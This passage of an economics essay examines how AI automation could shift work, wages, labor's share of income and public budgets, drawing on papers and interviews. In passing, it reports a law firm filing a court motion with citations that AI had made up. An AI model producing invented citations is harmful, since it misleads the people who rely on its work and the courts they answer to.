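These dates rest on a unit error. The paper gives the world's AI capacity as about 10²² operations per second but then uses the same number as operations per year, which makes capacity about 30 million times too small. It also counts only half a million full-time workers. With the units corrected and three billion workers, machines would have enough compute to start on physical work after about 50 years if compute grew 22 percent a year, or about 14 years if it doubled annually.

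The corrected figures also imply that the world already has several hundred times the compute needed to do everyone's cognitive work. Since people still do most of that work, either the estimate of the compute required is far too low or something other than compute is holding automation back. Automation of physical work is also limited by robot hands, sensors and training data, which the example leaves out.

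The 50 percent labor share is also an assumption, since the example sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at one and assigns half of all spending to each. If the two are harder to substitute than that, spending would keep shifting toward physical work, and labor's share would rise toward 100 percent until the robots arrived.

### Checking and deciding

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, but someone may still have to check the result. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax." Unlike a spreadsheet, AI can make plausible errors, so checking its work requires much of the expertise it was supposed to replace. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed a court motion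 with citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers caught them. Frey cites the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that once AI can do the work for almost nothing, people's limited capacity to check it and take responsibility for it becomes the main constraint.

If a person takes eight hours to write a document and two hours to check an AI draft properly, AI drafting lets them deliver four times as many documents. Drafting then takes none of their time, so only faster checking can raise their output further.

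Frey's evidence on how much time it takes to check AI's work is partly out of date. In one study, an AI assistant raised customer support workers' productivity by about 14 percent in a job where answers were easy to judge. In another, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, largely because they spent time instructing the tools, waiting for them and correcting their output. But those programmers used tools from early 2025, which were far less capable than today's agents.

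Some work is also much easier to check than other work. When an agent translates a program into another language, engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Computers can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. Where tests like these exist, machines can do most of the checking too. No such test exists for a legal strategy or a product plan, whose flaws may take years to appear.

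In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result are the real bottlenecks in software. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work. If so, eliminating the time they take would make a project 1.5 times as fast. But an agent that works alone for a day has to plan and test as well as write code, so AI can probably already do part of the other two-thirds.

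His evidence on reliability is more persuasive. Over about two years, AI agents became far more accurate, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. By reliability he means qualities such as giving consistent results, recognizing one's own mistakes and avoiding irreversible damage. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks can do those tasks alone, but if it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time, someone has to check all its work.

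People may also have to keep practicing work that AI could do, to stay good at judging it. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell studies jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few of these tasks adds little to output, because workers keep doing some of them for practice. Automating the rest adds more, because nobody needs the practice anymore. Small early gains in output from automating such jobs are therefore a poor guide to later gains.

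### Tasks reserved by law

Some tasks stay human because the law requires it, and a government can change the law. Utah has let an AI system renew existing prescriptions since early 2026. In October it also allowed a system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot runs for one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

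*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physician review loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

The last stage matters most for the bottleneck argument. If a doctor has to review every case, doctors' time limits the number of patients, however fast the AI is. If the service eventually treats 10,000 patients a week and a doctor checks 100 of them, review takes a hundredth as much doctor time per patient. A person would still oversee the system, but oversight would account for only a tiny share of what patients spend.

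Acne treatment is a cautious place to begin, and success there would not show that AI can safely prescribe chemotherapy. But *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists two more new AI pilots in Utah, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

Rules that require human workers for patient safety lose their justification as evidence accumulates that a machine is safe. Rules that reserve a role for people on principle may last longer, since many citizens would object to a machine legislator even if it made better laws. But few jobs raise that objection, so such rules could protect human authority without supporting many wages.

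### Teaching

An AI tutor can explain a lesson to any number of students at once, each at their own pace, but getting them to do the work may be the harder part of teaching. If that is the bottleneck, better explanations will add little, and schools will need teachers for as long as children work harder for a person than for a program. Adults who have chosen to study may need less pushing, so AI could replace their teachers sooner.

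### Bottlenecks that pay no wages

Some possible bottlenecks in an AI economy involve little human work. Narayanan notes that clinical trials of a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI designs it. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, regards any remaining human bottleneck as a sign that AI cannot yet do everything people can. Once it can, he expects extremely fast growth until land, energy and minerals become limiting.

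Such bottlenecks slow growth without raising the labor share, so slow growth doesn't prove that people are still needed. Suppose machines in the goods-and-care economy can both make goods and give care, but each pair also requires a plot of land, and only 100 plots exist. Output stops at 100 pairs, just as it did when only people could give care. But with plenty of machines, an extra worker adds nothing, so competition pushes wages toward zero and landowners collect nearly all the income.

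Who gains from a shortage depends on what is causing it. If data centers lack electricity because there are too few electricians to connect power stations, electricians' pay goes up. If the cause is a lack of land or copper, the money goes to the owners of land or mines. The same high electricity price could therefore raise or lower labor's share of income.

A ten-year clinical trial delays the first benefits of faster drug discovery by ten years. But companies can test many drugs at once, so the delay need not reduce the number of new drugs that arrive each year after that. The supply of volunteers and paid trial staff does limit that number. Part of the apparent biological bottleneck is therefore human, at least until machines can run the trials.

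### Where work is moving now

Recent hiring looks roughly as Baumol would have predicted. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reported that jobs in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023, and were approaching 14 to 15 percent of all jobs. The article attributed most of this growth to aging populations and backlogs from the pandemic, both of which would have increased hiring even without AI.

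In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (summarized in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms not hiring, rather than from layoffs, so it may not show up as higher unemployment.

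The report names AI as a possible cause, but the timing raises doubts about how much of the decline AI explains. The decline began five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms had reorganized their work around AI. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on how long the earlier trend would have continued. AI could easily have done a good deal to prolong the decline, even if it did little to start it.

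Productivity figures are just as hard to interpret. In an August 2026 essay for EIG, the economist Chad Syverson notes that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. But the speedup began before firms had spent much on AI. Industries that use more AI have tended to contribute more to the speedup, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Early studies have found that AI has had little effect on employment in either direction.

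Syverson also warns that productivity statistics may not show AI's benefits at first. When a company pays staff to reorganize around AI, statisticians count the cost but not the value of the reorganization, so measured productivity is too low for years and too high later.

He expects industries with slow productivity growth to absorb many displaced workers, as they have before, unless AI raises productivity too fast for people to move in time. Moving may be difficult even if productivity rises more slowly. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report for the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to leave shrinking occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven could switch with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Many of the new jobs would be in health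 care, construction and management.

The cost disease and an aging population both increase employment in health care, so hiring figures alone cannot separate their effects. Data on pay and prices would help. If AI is making office work cheap while care remains scarce, carers' wages should rise relative to those of office workers with similar skills.

Even with those figures, researchers could not tell whether people are running out of tasks. An occupation's name and headcount can stay the same while machines take over half of its workers' former tasks. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* also finds that standard statistics do not capture new kinds of work well. Gans wants researchers to record how workers divide their time among tasks before and after their employers adopt AI, and to measure the quality of the work that remains.

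## What a large share of spending would give people

Even complete records of who does which task would not show how well people live or how much influence they have. Arguments about both usually rely on the growth rate of output and labor's share of income. These figures combine very different goods and services using their prices, which would change enormously if machines made many things almost free.

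### How prices shape growth and income shares

Trammell, in an essay on GDP, defines growth in real consumption by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose machines make all the goods in an economy and people provide all the services. The quantity of goods doubles every year, while the quantity of services stays the same. Goods and services each start with half of all spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one half.

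| Year | Quantity of goods | Price of one good, in services | Human share of income | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1/64 | 89% | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | about 1/1,000 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1/1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Measured in services, the price of goods falls by three-quarters each time the machines double their output, so the machines' owners earn half as much as the year before despite selling twice as much. By year 10, people receive almost all the income and growth has nearly stopped, although the machines are still doubling their output every year.

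Growth over the ten years adds up to a doubling of total consumption. Output would have risen about 512-fold at year-0 prices and by 0.1 percent at year-10 prices. All three calculations are correct, and they differ only in how much weight they give to machine-made goods.

Returns on investment depend on the unit of measurement in the same way. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Imas and Trammell in June 2026, Trammell imagined a robot that could turn into 100 robots within a year. The return is roughly 10,000 percent when measured in robots. But if robots lose more than 99 percent of their value over that year, the investor can afford fewer ballet tickets than at the start.

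Prices might not fall this fast. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. More capable AI models had made computing power more valuable, so demand had kept up with the growing supply.

AI also shows how much measured growth can already depend on which year's prices are used. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) puts the growth of quality-adjusted AI output at more than 2,000 percent a year, far above the growth in spending on it. Suppose people spend $99 on other things in each of two years, while their spending on AI rises from $1 to $2. A 2,000 percent increase in AI output would then raise total output by 20 percent at the first year's prices and by about 2 percent at the second year's.

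### Slow growth in a transformed economy

Coey (2025) uses this arithmetic to argue against the view that AI will change little because the cost disease will hold back growth. His example works like the goods-and-care economy, with code in place of goods and houses in place of care, so growth eventually stops. An economy with more code than anyone can use then grows no faster than a stagnant one, but life in it is very different.

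Coey compares this with Nordhaus's work on lighting, where huge improvements mostly did not show up in GDP. The economist Diane Coyle similarly notes in Arab News' *A world of abundance?* that steam power and electricity took decades to affect official statistics, and that even then the measured gains in income were surprisingly modest.

But an economy can change a great deal without making people much richer. In Coey's example, living standards only double, because extra code is useless without extra houses. In the economy in the table, unlimited goods would raise living standards by at most 35 percent if σ were 0.3, but could raise them up to 512-fold if σ were 0.9. Growth eventually falls to zero in both cases, so the final growth rate doesn't show how much people have gained.

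Growth added up over the whole period is a better guide. Coey accepts this, but only if people keep dividing their spending the same way as they get richer and statisticians account properly for new and better products. Trammell thinks the error could go in either direction, with prosperity exploding while GDP does not, or the reverse.

Coey also expects σ to change. When one sector becomes very productive and another does not, inventors have a strong incentive to find substitutes for the expensive product, as they did when they developed recorded music as an alternative to live performance. Code will probably never substitute for a house, but it may substitute for many services that now seem just as irreplaceable.

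### What income lets people do

If people did receive nearly all the income, they might keep much of their present influence. Nottingham assumes that people who keep their wage share thereby keep influence. Firms would have to make what workers wanted to buy, and governments would get most of their revenue from taxing workers, who could also refuse to work.

In the interview with Patel, Imas shared Kulveit and colleagues' worry about people who live on government payments. He thinks company shares would offer some of the protection that wages do, because the law treats shares as property, but somebody would have to choose the right companies.

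How much power workers gain by refusing to work depends on who needs that work. If electricians are a bottleneck in production, a strike can stop factories and power stations. In Trammell's model, machines build more machines without human help, and people earn their high share of income by performing for and looking after one another. A strike by nurses or musicians would hurt their customers, most of whom are also workers, but the machines would keep running. A 99 percent share of income would therefore give workers much less leverage over a government or an arms manufacturer than if they earned it as a bottleneck in production.

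### Who earns the wages

A high labor share could also hide very unequal wages. Trammell warns that labor's share might stay substantial only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages become a vanishing part of GDP. Suppose labor receives 60 percent of income in a country of 100 million workers, and 10,000 stars earn five-sixths of all wages. Labor's share would look normal, but the other workers together would receive only 10 percent of income.

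Average pay can also mislead because it counts only the jobs that remain. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of tasks that stays human as long as at least one core task needs a person. In this model, automation can reduce both the number of jobs and total wages while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Suppose 100 jobs pay $60,000 each, and automation eliminates 80 of them but raises pay in the others to $90,000. Average pay rises by 50 percent, while total wages fall by 70 percent.

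Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. AI might do a doctor's paperwork and work out the diagnosis, but patients may still pay extra to hear it from a person who can support them. A singer can reach millions through recordings, while a doctor or nurse can see only so many patients, so spending on care would spread across many workers. This is a good reply if customers will pay for the human part. Imas says economists can't tell whether they will, because they lack data on what people would pay for a service with and without a person doing each task.

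Even widespread employment may not pay well. Imas cites research on American telephone operators, whose work phone companies automated between 1920 and 1940. The economy absorbed the operators, but at lower pay, and most were underemployed.

### Dependence on owners' spending

Patel raised a problem with an economy in which people mainly sell services to one another. They also buy machine-made goods, so some of their money keeps flowing to the owners of machines, and it returns to workers only if the owners buy human services. Suppose workers spend 20 percent of their income on machine-made goods and the rest on each other's services. If owners spend a fraction h of their own income on human services and the rest on machines and their products, labor's share settles at h/(h + 0.2):

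| Part of owners' income spent on human services | Labor share |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 5% |

Labor's share can collapse because owners prefer to buy more machines, even if workers' spending habits stay the same. The danger is smaller if most workers also own machines, since their dividends would support their spending on each other's labor.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) calculates how much owners would have to spend to make up for the lost purchases of the workers they replace. Suppose a worker earns $100 and a machine does the same job for $40. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent 80 percent of the other $70 on the industry's products. The industry loses $56 in sales, so owners would have to spend 93 percent of their $60 saving on its products to make up the loss. If the machine costs $50, even spending the entire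 saving would not be enough.

Imas doubts that the whole economy would shrink as a result, because that would require owners to stop investing as well as consuming. Advanced AI would give them a strong reason to build more data centers. But investment supports total demand even if none of the money goes to workers, so the economy could grow quickly while workers lost their customers.

Owners may also stop needing workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine and AI income can pay for further automation. Suppose owners receive $40 of every $100 of income and save 30 percent of it, or $12. If continued automation costs $15, the other $3 must come from workers' savings. Once owners receive $50, their savings cover the full $15, even if automation has reduced total income slightly. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors may start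 to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to decline.

A high labor share also depends on competition among the owners of the machines. In the table's economy, a single owner of all the machines would earn more by selling one unit of goods than by selling 1,024. That owner could keep half of all income by holding output at its year-0 level.

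### Jobs that last only while the law does

Clients pay lawyers partly because lawyers hold a license and can take responsibility for the result. Imas thinks such requirements will keep people involved regardless of how well they do the work. Trammell told Patel he considers such arrangements transitional, including the rule that judges, jurors and legislators must be human. People have reorganized their politics many times, from hunter-gatherer bands to empires, and he expects AI-run political systems to prevail if they prove much more efficient.

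History is weak evidence for that prediction, because every earlier political system had to rely on people. But keeping a person in the process will probably become a bigger drawback. If machines complete nine steps in nine minutes and the law requires a human signature that takes a day, the signature accounts for more than 99 percent of the total time. Patel expects firms to design whole production processes around AI systems that think far faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow.

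Workers whose influence came from jobs reserved for humans by law would need that influence to keep the law in place. Reserving a few positions of authority, such as judge and legislator, might preserve more human control than reserving millions of ordinary jobs, though the officeholders would have to use their power on behalf of everyone else.

### Buyers who always want more machines

In Trammell's model, people receive nearly all the income only if everyone eventually loses interest in more machine output. Contest goods such as weapons are one reason to doubt that this will happen. Another is that rich people who reinvest their wealth grow richer than those who spend it. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who pays for martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it can fund data centers.

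Imas replied that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration and ended up spending their fortunes on things like libraries. He also expects them to consume more if the returns on machines fall. Trammell thinks that some people already want to accumulate wealth without limit, but that they have not taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

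A state or a company can outlive its founders, so it escapes some of these limits. Suppose people spend 99 percent of their after-tax income on human services, but the government collects 40 percent of all income and spends it on military machines. Labor then receives about 59 percent of all income. That government still gets most of its revenue from workers, so it has reason to keep them productive. But a government that owned machines able to build more machines could expand its army without taxing anyone.

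The labor share might not reflect such a change. Patel asked whether the share could be high in a world with von Neumann probes, self-replicating spacecraft that settle one solar system after another. Trammell thought it possible, "the way we usually count it." People might then earn most of the income in the official accounts while machines controlled most of the matter and energy.

### Public budgets

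The influence people have through taxation depends on how much revenue labor provides and what public services cost. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models both for the European Union, where governments tax labor income at about 37 percent and capital income at about 20 percent. Public services such as schools and hospitals are labor-intensive, with wages making up 78 percent of the value they add, compared with 46 percent in the private sector.

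In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 percent of public-service tasks. Wages rise by 2.8 percent, but capital income rises by 23 percent when public services keep up with demand. Tax revenue therefore grows more slowly than the economy. The effect on the deficit, in percentage points of value added (roughly, GDP before sales taxes), depends on what governments do with public services:

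| | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Income shifts from labor to capital | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Spending on services, net of consumption tax | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Growth in output | 12% | 14% |

(The first column does not add up exactly because of rounding.) The increase of 0.87 points is about two-thirds of what the European Commission expects population aging to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070. Baumol's cost disease accounts for less than a tenth of a point, because public services become only 1.5 percent more expensive relative to private goods. Most of the increase comes from taxing capital more lightly than labor.

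Faster automation of schools and hospitals makes their services cheaper, but in this model it slightly increases the deficit if services grow with demand. The savings become capital income, which governments tax lightly, while the larger economy increases demand for services. Governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

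The result is uncertain because it depends on two assumptions. Bastani and colleagues assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only with wages, their share of value added would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, more than enough to cover the gap. On the other hand, the model assumes full employment, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

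It also depends on the labor share falling. If Baumol's mechanism instead pushed that share toward 100 percent, governments taxing income at today's rates would collect about 37 percent of value added, compared with 29 percent now. At a labor share of zero, they would collect about 20 percent and would have to tax capital more heavily or cut services.

Taxing capital is harder when its owners live abroad. If foreign investors finance all the additional machines and pay tax only in their home countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, even if public services do not grow. If European governments can tax the income where the machines operate, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points when they stay fixed.
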